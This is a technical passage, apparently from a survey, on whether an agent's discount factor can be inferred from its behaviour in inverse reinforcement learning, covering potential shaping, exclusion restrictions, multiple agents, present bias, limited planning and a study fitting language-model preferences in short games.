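Cao and colleagues' formula is an example of potential shaping, applied to the reward λ log π(a|s) with Φ = −V, where V(s) can be any number in each state. The shaping subtracts γV(s) from the reward for entering state s and adds V(s) to the reward for leaving it, where γ is the discount factor, so the two changes cancel after discounting.

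### Assuming a discount factor that is slightly wrong

Because behaviour can't determine γ, an observer might assume a plausible value, infer the reward, and hope that a small error in γ does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2023) remark in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Skalse and Abate study whether an inference method is robust to a mistaken assumption. They call a method robust if every reward it could infer from the agent's behaviour has the same optimal policies as the agent's true reward. They prove that no method is robust to a wrong γ if its model of the agent is unaffected by potential shaping, which is true of both optimal and softmax choice. The only exception is when the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

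This was a demanding test, since a single difference in the optimal policies counts as failure. Skalse and Abate presumed that when the assumed γ is close to the true one, the policies would at least be similar, and left the question for later. The following year they found that this isn't guaranteed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions:

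1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that differ from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the expected reward. Take the smallest version, treating the rewards as a vector and measuring its length.
2. Rescale both vectors to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, no guarantee can keep the distance between the inferred and true rewards below 0.5. This holds whichever discount factor the observer uses to measure the distance.

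By their own formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between reward functions. They call this distance very large and say it corresponds to nearly perpendicular reward functions, but perpendicular ones are about 0.71 apart. An error of 0.5 is still large, because a reward function that treats all policies as equally good is exactly 0.5 away from any that doesn't, so an observer who inferred nothing could do as well.

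The paper explains the result with a small problem in which an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour with one stop. Suppose the agent's true discount factor γ is 0.95. Going straight gives a reward of 5, while the detour gives 950 on the first step and −1,000 on the second. The detour is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0 to the agent, so it goes straight. An observer who assumes γ = 0.94 would value the detour at 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10 and expect an agent with these rewards to take it. The observer would therefore reject the true reward function and settle on a wrong one.

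These are worst-case results. A method counts as "not robust" if it fails on a single pair of reward functions, even if it does well on nearly all the others. The example with the detour needs sums of about 1,000 to move a decision by 10, and an observer might reasonably rule those out. But smaller sums are enough if they recur. Suppose the improvement also brought a one-off benefit of 57 and an upkeep cost of 3 every week from next week on, figures that would not look strange in a business. Together these are worth nothing at γ = 0.95 and 10 at γ = 0.94, which equals the price of the improvement.

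By contrast, Skalse and Abate find that an error of any size in the softmax model's temperature leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent rewarded for only one particular transition. No two such reward functions differ by potential shaping, so the proof no longer works. They add that γ then has no effect on which policies are optimal, but this isn't always true when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an agent choosing between an even chance of the reward in one step and the certainty of it in ten should wait only if γ is above about 0.93.

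### Agents that discount in other ways

The ambiguity remains if the agent doesn't discount exponentially. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) first had to decide what such an agent would do, since its preferences can change over time. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on successive steps. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

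The person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership.

Skalse and Abate study softmax versions of these agents, mainly in problems that must end within a fixed number of steps. They show that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward only up to a matching form of potential shaping, in which the observer can subtract any number from all the Q-values in a state. The new rewards generally have no simple formula, so the observer has to work them out backwards from the last step.

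They also show that the ambiguity matters when the observer wants to know what an agent with the same rewards but a different discount function would do. The two discount functions need only give different weights to the next step. For example, a hyperbolic agent with α = 0.2 gives the next step a weight of 0.83, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 gives it 0.9. If the agent's actions affect which state comes next, an observer with a perfect record of the hyperbolic agent's choices still could not work out what the exponential discounter should do with the same rewards. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the observer's error can be when it assumes the wrong discount function.

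An observer who doesn't know the rewards can't tell from one policy whether an agent's preferences change over time, either. The naive gym-goer buys a membership and then goes home. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 would do the same if buying the membership were worth +1 instead of −1, perhaps because they like the idea of belonging to a gym. For that person, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 once they have joined, so they never planned to do it.

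### What the agent's own claim adds

The business agent says that it maximises long-run value. This claim supplies the missing reward function only if it is true and makes clear what counts as value.

If "value" means the profit in the accounts and the claim is true, the hidden cost in the earlier example can't exist unless it appears in the accounts. The observer then knows the reward function and can use the methods of the previous section. But if "value" also covers disruption to other work, the firm's reputation, or anything else the agent thinks important, the claim rules out very little. A sincere agent with γ = 0.99 could refuse the improvement because it puts the hidden costs at 90. The definition of value has to be complete, because one unknown reward was enough to leave γ undetermined in the two-state problem.

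"Long-run" is also a claim about γ, the quantity the observer is trying to measure. The observer can use the agent's account of what it values to fix the rewards and then test whether the agent is patient, but if the observer also takes the agent's word on patience, there is nothing left to test. Nor can the observer use the same choices to confirm the agent's account of its values, because every γ has a reward function that fits those choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's wider result, on jointly inferring an agent's reward and how it makes decisions, makes this harder still.

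A vague claim can still be useful if it gives the owner something to check. If the agent is as patient as γ = 0.99 and has judged the earnings correctly, its refusal implies that it sees more than 89 in costs beyond the price. The owner can ask what those costs are and look for evidence of them outside the agent's choices.

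## Data and assumptions that make the discount factor estimable

Changing the price of the improvement did not help the business owner to separate a hidden cost from a low discount factor γ. Varying the earnings works better. Suppose one version of the improvement earns 1 a week and a larger version earns 2, and the agent will pay up to 9 for the smaller one and up to 28 for the larger. If both have the same hidden cost c, then

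γ/(1−γ) − c = 9

2γ/(1−γ) − c = 28

Subtracting removes c and leaves γ/(1−γ) = 19, so γ is 0.95 and the hidden cost is 10.

This estimate of γ assumes that the hidden disruption is the same for both versions. If the larger version were twice as disruptive, the agent would pay up to 9 for the smaller version and up to 18 for the larger one. The owner would then wrongly conclude that γ is 0.9 and couldn't detect the mistake from the two prices.

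### Exclusion restrictions

The owner relied on an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some variable changes future rewards but not the present one. Here the variable is weekly earnings, and the present reward includes the hidden cost.

De Groote and Verboven (2019) used this idea in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, a study of solar panels in Flanders. The government subsidised panels mainly by paying households for the electricity they generated over many years, and it changed the terms for new adopters several times. A change in the promised payments alters what a household will receive later but not what it pays for panels today, so the response of demand helps to estimate γ. De Groote and Verboven estimated a discount rate of about 15% a year, or a yearly γ of about 0.87. At that rate, 20 annual payments of 1 are worth 6.3 today, compared with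 14.9 at a rate of 3%. The estimate would also reflect any doubt households had about whether the government would keep paying.

In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) work out what an observer can infer about the discount factor from an exclusion restriction when they know almost nothing else about the rewards. They assume softmax choice with a temperature of 1 and an agent that knows the true transition probabilities. They also need a reference action, such as waiting, whose reward is the same in every state. The level of that reward doesn't matter, so it can be set to zero.

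Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and label waiting as action 0. The derivation has four steps:

1. Under softmax, the value of a state exceeds the Q-value of waiting by m(s) = −log π(0|s). The less often the agent waits, the more its other options must be worth.
2. Waiting earns nothing now, so its Q-value is γ times the expected value of the next state. Therefore V(s) = m(s) + γE₀[V(s′)], where E₀ is the expectation after waiting. Applying this repeatedly makes V(s) the discounted sum of the m's that the agent would meet if it waited for ever. The observer can compute that sum for any candidate γ.
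3. For any other action a, the log odds of choosing it over waiting are r(s,a) + γG(s), where G(s) = E_a[V(s′)] − E₀[V(s′)] is the future advantage of a over waiting.
4. Now assume that a has the same immediate reward in two states, x and y. Subtracting the log odds in y from those in x removes the reward:

log[π(a|x)/π(0|x)] − log[π(a|y)/π(0|y)] = γ[G(x) − G(y)]

This is Abbring and Daljord's moment condition. The left side is how much more readily the agent takes the action in x than in y. The right side is how much more the action improves the agent's future in x than in y, multiplied by how much the agent cares about the next step, γ, which is the only unknown.

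The equation can have more than one solution, though economists often write as if it had only one. G also depends on γ, because a patient agent counts consequences that an impatient one ignores. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, the left side is 0.040. An agent with γ = 0.34 faces a difference in incentives of about 0.118, and 0.34 × 0.118 is about 0.040. For an agent with γ = 0.95, later consequences cancel most of the early advantage, so the difference is about 0.042, and 0.95 × 0.042 is also about 0.040. The same behaviour therefore fits a very impatient agent and a fairly patient one.

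Still, having two candidates for γ is far better than knowing only that it lies between 0 and 1. Abbring and Daljord prove that the solutions are isolated points and that only finitely many lie below any limit less than 1, such as 0.999. The right side of the equation is a power series in γ, and unless the series is constant, the solutions can't accumulate at any point below 1. The proof needs either a difference in the log odds between the two states or a difference in incentives at the next step.

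Magnac and Thesmar had already found a restriction that yields a single discount factor, which is γ = 0.31 on the same data. The restriction requires two states to have the same "current value", which combines immediate rewards with the value of choosing the reference action next period. This requirement is hard to justify in practice, since few real events would change an agent's prospects without changing the current value. Abbring and Daljord point out that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result to support the simpler assumption about immediate rewards, even though that assumption doesn't guarantee a single discount factor.

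### When an exclusion restriction gives one answer

The moment condition has at most one solution if the reference action erases the effects of earlier choices. The standard example is John Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, a bus fleet manager who decided each month whether to replace an engine. A new engine resets the mileage to zero. If replacement is the reference action, its value is the same at every mileage and drops out of the comparison, so G no longer depends on γ and the equation is linear in γ. More generally, if taking the reference action ρ times in a row erases the effects of earlier choices, the equation is a polynomial with at most ρ solutions.

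A known end date also helps, because in the last period the agent has no future to consider and its choices depend only on immediate rewards. If those rewards were the same one period earlier, any change in behaviour between the two periods comes from the agent's concern for the future, and at most one value of γ is consistent with that change. The business owner could announce a closing date and compare the agent's behaviour in the final two weeks, if the agent believed the announcement.

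The discount factor can't be estimated if the agent's choices have no lasting consequences. Abbring and Daljord give the example of firms that can enter and leave a market for free. These firms take whatever profit is available each period, so a firm with γ = 0.5 behaves the same as one with γ = 0.99.

Data can sometimes contradict an exclusion restriction. Suppose the agent in the three-state example takes the action in state y 48% of the time instead of 49%. The left side of the equation doubles to 0.080, and no γ between 0 and 1 solves it, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Noise could produce the same result, since an error of one percentage point in an estimated probability would be enough. And if a false restriction gives an equation that does have a solution, the data can't show that the restriction is false.

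Using several restrictions narrows the set, because the true γ must solve all the equations. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90, and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They then added noise too small to change any choice probability at two decimal places. The solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so the equations no longer shared a solution. Picking the closest match would have suggested a γ of about 0.2. They recommend keeping every value that comes close enough to solving both equations, which here gives two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. These ranges are wide, but the second includes the true value, 0.90.

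### Assuming a formula for the rewards

An observer with no good exclusion restriction can assume that the rewards follow a formula with a few unknown numbers in it. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters*, use the form

r(s,a) = r₀(s,a) + θ₁f₁(s,a) + … + θₚfₚ(s,a)

The observer knows r₀ and the functions f₁ to fₚ, but not the weights θ₁ to θₚ. For a firm, r₀ might be the profit from current sales, and the weights might be the costs of opening a plant or adding capacity.

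The formula helps because, for any fixed γ, the discounted sums are linear in the weights. The observer can therefore try a range of values for γ, solve directly for the best-fitting weights at each one, and choose the γ with the smallest misfit. Komarova and colleagues show that this generically identifies both γ and the weights, meaning in all but special cases.

In the earlier problem with 20 states and three actions, the reward function had 60 unknown numbers and the policy supplied only 40. Defining the reward by a formula with five weights reduces the unknowns to six, counting γ. But a formula with a separate weight for each state-action pair would bring back all 60, and γ would again be undetermined.

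Komarova and colleagues applied the method to the American cement industry, where firms decide whether to enter a market and how much capacity to build. They estimated γ alongside a fixed operating cost and 25 costs of changing capacity, and report a γ within the range economists commonly assume. Their estimate of γ doesn't depend on how the observer fixes the level of the reference reward. Abbring and Daljord's equation requires that level to be the same in every state, or at least to vary in a known way.

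However, the estimate may reflect the assumed formula rather than the agent's actual time preference. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 values an amount of money at its square root, so that 400 is worth only twice as much to it as 100. To give up 10 now, it needs about 12.3 one step later. An observer who assumes that the agent values money in proportion to its amount would estimate γ as 10/12.3, or about 0.81. Testing longer delays and larger sums would not reveal the error, because this agent chooses between any two single payments exactly as a proportional one with γ = 0.81 would. To detect the square-root valuation, the observer would need a different kind of choice, such as one between a single payment and several payments spread over time.

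Estimating γ also depends on what is assumed about the distribution of the random part of choice. According to Abbring and Daljord, Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showed that a parametric reward no longer gives a single γ unless that distribution is assumed to be known, as it is in softmax. With almost no restriction on the distribution, every γ from 0 to 1 fits again.

### Several agents with the same rewards

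If several agents want the same things but differ in patience, comparing their behaviour can provide information that one agent's behaviour cannot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive-care doctors who share a goal but differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators.

The formula from Cao and colleagues shows why comparison helps. For an agent with discount factor γ₁, policy π₁ and values V₁, the reward must equal λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E[V₁(s′)], where λ is the temperature. A second agent with the same reward gives a second expression for it. Setting the two equal gives

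λ log[π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)] = W(s) − E[U(s′)]

where W = V₂ − V₁ and U = γ₂V₂ − γ₁V₁. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied next states, the observer can solve for W and U, up to constants. An observer who also knows γ₁ and γ₂ can then work out V₁ and V₂, and from them the reward. This is the case that Cao and colleagues studied, as did Rolland and colleagues (2022) in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning*. Both identify the reward up to a constant, but both take the discount factors as given.

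When the discount factors are unknown, two agents are not enough. For any two different guesses, the observer can set

V₁ = (U − γ₂W)/(γ₂ − γ₁)

and V₂ = V₁ + W, which reproduces both W and U exactly. If the reward can be any function of state and action, every pair of distinct discount factors therefore fits. A third agent adds one unknown function, V₃, but two new equations. V₁ then has to satisfy two formulas in every state, and most guesses fail.

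Yao and colleagues found this pattern in a grid search. They tried every combination of discount factors at intervals of 0.01 in three small simulated tasks and checked whether any shared reward reproduced the agents' policies. With three agents, only the true combination passed in each task. When they removed one agent from the simplest task, every pair of distinct values passed. About 40% of the rewards that came with those pairs did badly in modified versions of the task, where agents that followed them lost on average more than half of the achievable value.

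The result for three agents is probably too optimistic in the simplest task. The actions there matter only in the starting state, so three agents supply six independent choice probabilities. The unknowns are three discount factors and at least three differences between rewards, so there are at least as many unknowns as probabilities. Other combinations of these unknowns may fit perfectly but fall between the points of the grid. The finding is more convincing in the other two tasks, where the actions matter in many more states.

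### Yao and colleagues' two algorithms

A grid search over just three discount factors involves a million combinations, so Yao and colleagues developed two faster methods. Both use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next discount factors to try based on the results so far, and solve for the best shared reward at each trial.

Their first algorithm is for agents that make no mistakes. It extends a method by Ng and Russell, which looks for a reward that maximises the total gap between the best and second-best actions while keeping the agent's action at least as good as every alternative. The obvious way to extend this to several agents is to add up their gaps. In the simplest task, this returned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, giving two different agents the same value.

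In that task, the agent can go straight for a final reward of 10 or stop on the way for a reward of 6 or 7. Under the true rewards, the direct route is best for γ below about 0.43, the stop for 6 is best from there up to about 0.88, and the stop for 7 is best above that. The naive method put a reward only on the final state. An agent with γ = 0 then strongly prefers the direct route, which produces one very large gap. An agent with γ = 1 is indifferent to when it arrives, so all three routes tie. The method allows ties, and the large gap for one agent outweighed the zero gaps for the other two.

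Yao and colleagues fixed this in two steps. For each trial set of distinct discount factors, they first find the choices for which some reward could make an agent's action strictly better than the alternatives, and reject the set if any two agents remain indistinguishable. They then maximise the smallest of these gaps instead of the total, so that a large gap for one agent cannot make up for a small gap for another. This gave discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. The order is right, although 0.35 lies outside the true range for the middle agent.

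Their second algorithm is for softmax agents. For each trial set, it looks for the most random policies that a single reward could explain and that match the real agents' discounted state visits. With one agent and a known γ, this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the observed choices. The equivalence fails when γ is unknown, because this likelihood gives later choices less weight. Changing γ therefore changes the weights as well as the predictions, and the highest likelihood may belong to a reward that doesn't reproduce the agents' behaviour. For this reason, the algorithm checks each trial set for a match with that behaviour.

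The estimates were again in the right order but often far off. In the simplest task, true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 were estimated as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, so the middle agent's estimated horizon was more than 5 steps instead of 2. Yao and colleagues explain that the algorithm accepts approximate matches, so more combinations pass than in the exact test. These estimates could support a claim that one agent is more patient than another, but not about how patient either is.

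Even ranking agents by discount factor requires that they share the same reward. Suppose two business agents both have γ = 0.95, but the improvement has a hidden cost of 10 for only one of them. At a price of 10, that agent refuses and the other accepts. An observer who assumed that neither agent had a hidden cost would infer that γ is below 0.909 for the agent that refused and above 0.909 for the one that accepted.

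### Present-biased agents

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has two parameters, the discount factor γ and an extra penalty β on every delayed reward. An observer who knows the rewards can estimate both from two kinds of choice. When both options lie in the future, β cancels, so an agent that is indifferent between 10 in five steps and 11.1 in six has γ = 0.9. When one option is immediate, the comparison gives the product βγ. If the same agent needs 15.9 in one step to give up 10 now, βγ is 0.63 and β is 0.7. An observer who only sees choices between now and the next step would conclude that γ is 0.63.

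If the rewards are unknown, the observer needs exclusion restrictions here as well, and more of them, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang proposed this approach in 2015 for agents that may also misjudge their own future impatience. Abbring and Daljord argue that Fang and Wang's main theorem does not establish that the parameters are identified.

An observer can offer a binding commitment to tell naive agents from sophisticated ones, which foresee that they will change their minds. The business agent with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.92 wants to buy the improvement for 10 in four weeks' time, but will refuse when the time comes. The planned purchase is worth 0.7 × 0.92⁴ × (11.5 − 10), or about 0.75, to the agent today. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to 0.75 now for a contract that forced it to buy the improvement. A naive agent would pay nothing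 for the contract, because it expects to buy the improvement anyway.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers an agent's preferences and discounting together from its route through a small town. It uses the hyperbolic formula instead of β and γ. In one example, Alice behaves like a naive agent. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes just before she arrives. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. Beth behaves like a sophisticated agent and takes a longer path to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

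The method assigns a prior probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting, type of agent and randomness, then updates these probabilities according to how likely each combination was to produce the observed route. The result for Alice is that either her choices are very random, or she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. If she liked the café much more, she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

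Modelling time inconsistency helps most clearly when an agent's most frequent choice isn't what it prefers. Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. That probability is not much above 0.5, though it rises if the observer's prior makes very random behaviour less likely. The strength of discounting is also uncertain, because a steeper discounter who likes the café more would take much the same route. Nor is time inconsistency needed to explain Beth's detour if she wanted to eat at a noodle shop and didn't know that it was closed.

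### Producing an estimate

An observer who doesn't know the rewards can combine these methods as follows:

1. Fix the length of a step, and estimate the choice probabilities and transition probabilities from the records.
2. State the assumption that will stand in for the missing rewards, and the reason for believing it, before looking at any estimate of γ.
3. Check that the agent's choices have consequences that differ between the states, dates or agents under comparison.
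4. Compute the misfit for every γ on a fine grid from 0 to nearly 1, and keep all the values that fit within sampling error, including separate ranges.
5. Add further restrictions, agents or delays, and keep the values that fit all of them. If none do, at least one assumption is wrong or the data are too noisy.
6. For each surviving γ, work out the rewards that go with it and predict what the agent would do in a new situation where the predictions differ. Then try that situation.

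Abbring and Daljord recommend estimating γ before the rewards, as in steps 4 and 6, so that a mistaken formula for the rewards can't distort the estimate.

It is tempting to replace step 4 with cross-validation, in which the observer fits a reward at each γ using part of the data and picks the γ that best predicts the rest. With few demonstrations, this can make a patient agent look impatient. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as a form of overfitting. A larger γ allows more policies to be optimal for some reward, so a small sample is more likely to match a wrong one by chance. They prove an upper limit on how much value the learned policy can lose compared with the agent's own. Measured in units of the largest possible reward, it simplifies to

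H₀ − h + ch²

where H₀ is the agent's true horizon, 1/(1−γ), and h is the horizon that the observer uses when fitting the reward. The number c is large when there are few demonstrations. Lengthening h towards the truth reduces the limit through the −h term, but raises it through the overfitting term ch². With little data, the lowest point is at a horizon much shorter than the agent's.

The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If the true γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 on this scale. For a task with 100 states and 100 demonstrations, the theorem's upper bound on the loss never drops below 99 at the usual 95% confidence level.

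Xu and colleagues tested two standard inference methods on four simulated tasks with a true γ of 0.99. They measured error by counting the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the agent. For every amount of data they tried, the γ that predicted best was below the true one. When they chose γ by cross-validation, the chosen value fell sharply and then gradually rose as they added demonstrations. They searched only values below 0.99, so the experiments can't show whether a γ above the true value would have predicted just as well.

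A γ that predicts well is useful for imitating the agent, but it isn't an estimate of the agent's patience. An observer can measure the bias in the estimate by simulating agents with a known γ in the same task, recording as many choices as the real agent made, and running the same estimation on those choices. If simulated agents with γ = 0.99 typically come out at 0.9, then an estimate of 0.9 for the real agent is not evidence that it is impatient.

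## Telling impatience from limited planning

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent considers all the future consequences of each action. Suppose the business agent is perfectly patient (γ = 1) but plans only nine weeks ahead. The improvement costs 10 and earns 1 a week, so the agent counts only 9 in earnings and rejects it. An observer who assumed unlimited planning would conclude, as before, that γ is at most 0.909.

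Offering the improvement at other prices doesn't show whether an agent is impatient or has a limited planning depth. A patient agent with a planning depth of h weeks looks only h weeks ahead, so it will pay up to h for an income of 1 a week. An agent with unlimited depth and a weekly discount factor of γ will pay up to γ/(1−γ). These limits are equal when γ = h/(h+1), so a patient agent with a depth of nine weeks makes the same choice at every price as a discounter with γ = 0.9. For a depth of 99 weeks, the matching discount factor is 0.99.

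An agent can also be both impatient and limited in how far ahead it plans. With γ = 0.95 and a planning depth of nine weeks, it would give up at most 7.0 for the improvement, though the whole stream is worth 19 at that discount factor. An observer who ignored planning depth would estimate γ as 0.88.

### Moving the payment instead of the price

The two explanations come apart when the observer offers a single payment and varies its date. The table gives the most that each agent would pay now for a payment of 20:

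| Payment arrives in | γ = 0.9, unlimited depth | γ = 1, depth of nine weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 11.8 | 20 |
| 9 weeks | 7.7 | 20 |
| 10 weeks | 7.0 | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 2.4 | 0 |

The discounter's price falls by a tenth with each week of delay, while the limited planner's price stays at 20 and then drops to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) states the general point as a proposition. Weights that are zero from some step onwards can't equal γᵏ, or any multiple of it, because γᵏ never reaches zero.

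Real planners rarely ignore everything beyond the cut-off. A chess program that searches a few moves ahead also scores the position it reaches, to estimate the value of the rest of the game. If the score is accurate, the depth of the search doesn't affect the choice. So a short planning depth looks like impatience only when the agent undervalues what comes after the cut-off. A business agent that judged its position in week nine only by its cash balance would count 9 for the improvement and refuse. If it also valued the equipment at 5, it would count 14 and buy.

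### Noisy forecasts that look like discounting

An agent might look as far ahead as it likes and still see distant rewards less clearly than near ones. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that a perfectly patient agent of this kind can behave like a hyperbolic discounter. The derivation has four steps:

1. Before thinking about a particular reward, the agent has a prior belief about rewards of that type. Their values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σᵤ².
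2. The agent imagines the reward, which is t periods away, and gets an estimate s = u + ε. Here u is the true value and ε is random noise with mean zero. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, so it equals σ_ε²t.
3. The agent combines the estimate with the prior by Bayes' rule. The result is an average of s and μ in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance. The weight on the estimate is therefore

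D(t) = (1/σ_ε²t) / (1/σ_ε²t + 1/σᵤ²) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σᵤ²

4. The noise averages out to zero, so the agent's average forecast is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If μ is zero, this is D(t)u, the true value multiplied by a hyperbolic discount function.

The parameter α is the variance of the noise in a one-period forecast divided by the variance of the rewards. With α = 0.1, rewards one, ten and fifty periods away get weights of 0.91, 0.5 and 0.17. The apparent discount rate starts at 10% a period and falls to 5% by the tenth, though none of these numbers corresponds to anything in the agent's preferences.

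In the business example, suppose the improvement wears out after 15 weeks. It earns 15 in total, but an agent with α = 0.1 and μ = 0 that forecasts each week separately would on average expect only 8.9, which is less than the price. If the improvement lasted forever, the same agent would buy it, as any plain hyperbolic discounter would.

The agent shades its forecasts towards the prior mean μ, which differs from true discounting in a way that cannot be seen when μ = 0. If μ is 1 and α is 0.1, a reward ten periods away that is worth 5 looks like 3, one worth 1 still looks like 1, and one worth nothing looks like 0.5. A discounter would cut the 5 and the 1 by the same proportion. An observer who offers only unusually good delayed rewards will not notice this difference.

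Noisy forecasts also produce the preference reversals that people usually take as a sign of hyperbolic discounting. The agent's forecast of an event improves as the event gets closer, so it may change its mind. It has no self-control problem and no wish to bind itself in advance, but a naive hyperbolic discounter wouldn't pay for a binding contract either. An agent that pays for one is probably not just a noisy forecaster, but an agent that declines could be a noisy forecaster or a naive hyperbolic discounter.

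Gabaix and Laibson predict less apparent discounting when an agent knows the subject well, has longer to think, or has fewer other demands on its attention. Part of the evidence they cite comes from monkeys that chose as if they discounted by 10% per second in an abstract task on a computer screen. When Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden gave the same monkeys a foraging task with similar timing, the monkeys showed very little discounting. A rate of 10% per second is implausible for an animal that has to find food, so confusion about the abstract task is a better explanation than impatience.

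### When a lower γ makes better plans

An agent that cares about the distant future may also do better by planning as if it didn't, if its model of the world is inaccurate. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is choosing between two machines that earn the same, but one costs 5 more. The agent has to estimate the difference in their weekly earnings, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. At γ = 0.99, an income of 1 a week is worth 99, so a typical error of 0.1 a week shifts the comparison by 9.9. The agent therefore buys the more expensive machine about 31% of the time. If it planned with γ = 0.9, the same error would shift the comparison by only 0.9, and it would almost always buy the cheaper one.

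Planning with a low γ also has a drawback. If the more expensive machine really earned 0.2 more a week, its extra earnings would be worth several times the extra 5 it costs. An agent planning with γ = 0.99 would choose it about 93% of the time, but one planning with γ = 0.9 almost never would.

In 2015, Nan Jiang and three co-authors proved a general version of this trade-off for planners that estimate transition probabilities from limited data. As the planning γ falls below the true one, one part of their upper bound on the loss grows because the planner neglects rewards that matter. The other part shrinks because errors in the model build up over fewer steps and fewer policies can look best by chance. In their simulations, the best γ for planning rose towards the true one as the planner got more data. This effect can make a patient agent look impatient, as can the bias that Xu and colleagues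 found, though that bias comes from the observer's shortage of data rather than the agent's.

An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 because its model is poor is harder to detect than one with a planning cut-off, because it will pass every test of exponential discounting at 0.9. Its behaviour differs from that of an impatient agent only when its model improves, since it then has a reason to plan with a higher γ.

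### Fitting patience and planning together

An observer can include both impatience and limited planning in one model and test which better explains the data. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models that play short games with a scripted partner. The games last one to five rounds, and the prompt states the partner's rule. In each round the language model picks a number from 0 to 10. Depending on the game, this number is a contribution to a shared fund, a contribution towards preventing a loss, or the effort it puts into extracting a shared resource.

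Their Preference-Behavior Model has a part for what the language model values and a part for how it decides. The first consists of weights on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. The second includes a discount factor γ (which they write as δ) and a probability ω that a given decision takes only the current round into account. With the remaining probability, the decision takes all the remaining rounds into account. The probability of an action is

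P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_one(a)] + ε/11

where P_full and P_one are softmax probabilities based on full planning and one-round planning, with an added tendency to repeat or avoid the last action. The rate of purely random choices is ε, spread over the 11 possible actions.

Offering a player the same choice repeatedly can separate γ from ω. Suppose the player can give up 10 in this round to gain 12 in the next. A careful player with γ = 0.8 values the 12 at 9.6, so it refuses every time. A careful player with γ = 1 and ω = 0.5 refuses half the time. Abels and colleagues ran 100 of their 500 scenarios ten times each, which should help. But a player that chooses at random would also give mixed answers, so the temperature and ε could explain the behaviour instead of γ and ω. At γ = 0 the two kinds of planning coincide, so ω has no effect.

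The paper reports fitted values for the preferences but not for γ or ω, and it doesn't test how well the data separate the two. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting everything jointly doesn't guarantee a unique split between preferences and decision-making. The priors favour far-sighted play, with medians of 0.84 for γ and 0.16 for ω. If the games carried no information about either, the fit would return roughly those values, which a reader could mistake for mild impatience and occasional short-sightedness.

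The full model predicted unseen choices better than a version with no discounting, no one-round planning and almost no randomness. Since that version changes all three at once, the comparison can't show which feature was needed. The model also allows only two planning depths, one round or all rounds. It would have to describe a player that always looks two rounds ahead as a mixture of one-round and full planning, perhaps with a lower γ.

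One-off choices can remove the need for planning altogether. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of these, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving some up for an environmental cause. Without instructions about what to value, three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) chose as if they cared about the other party's payoff about as much as their own, and a good deal about the environment. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff and less weight to the environment than in the one-off choices.

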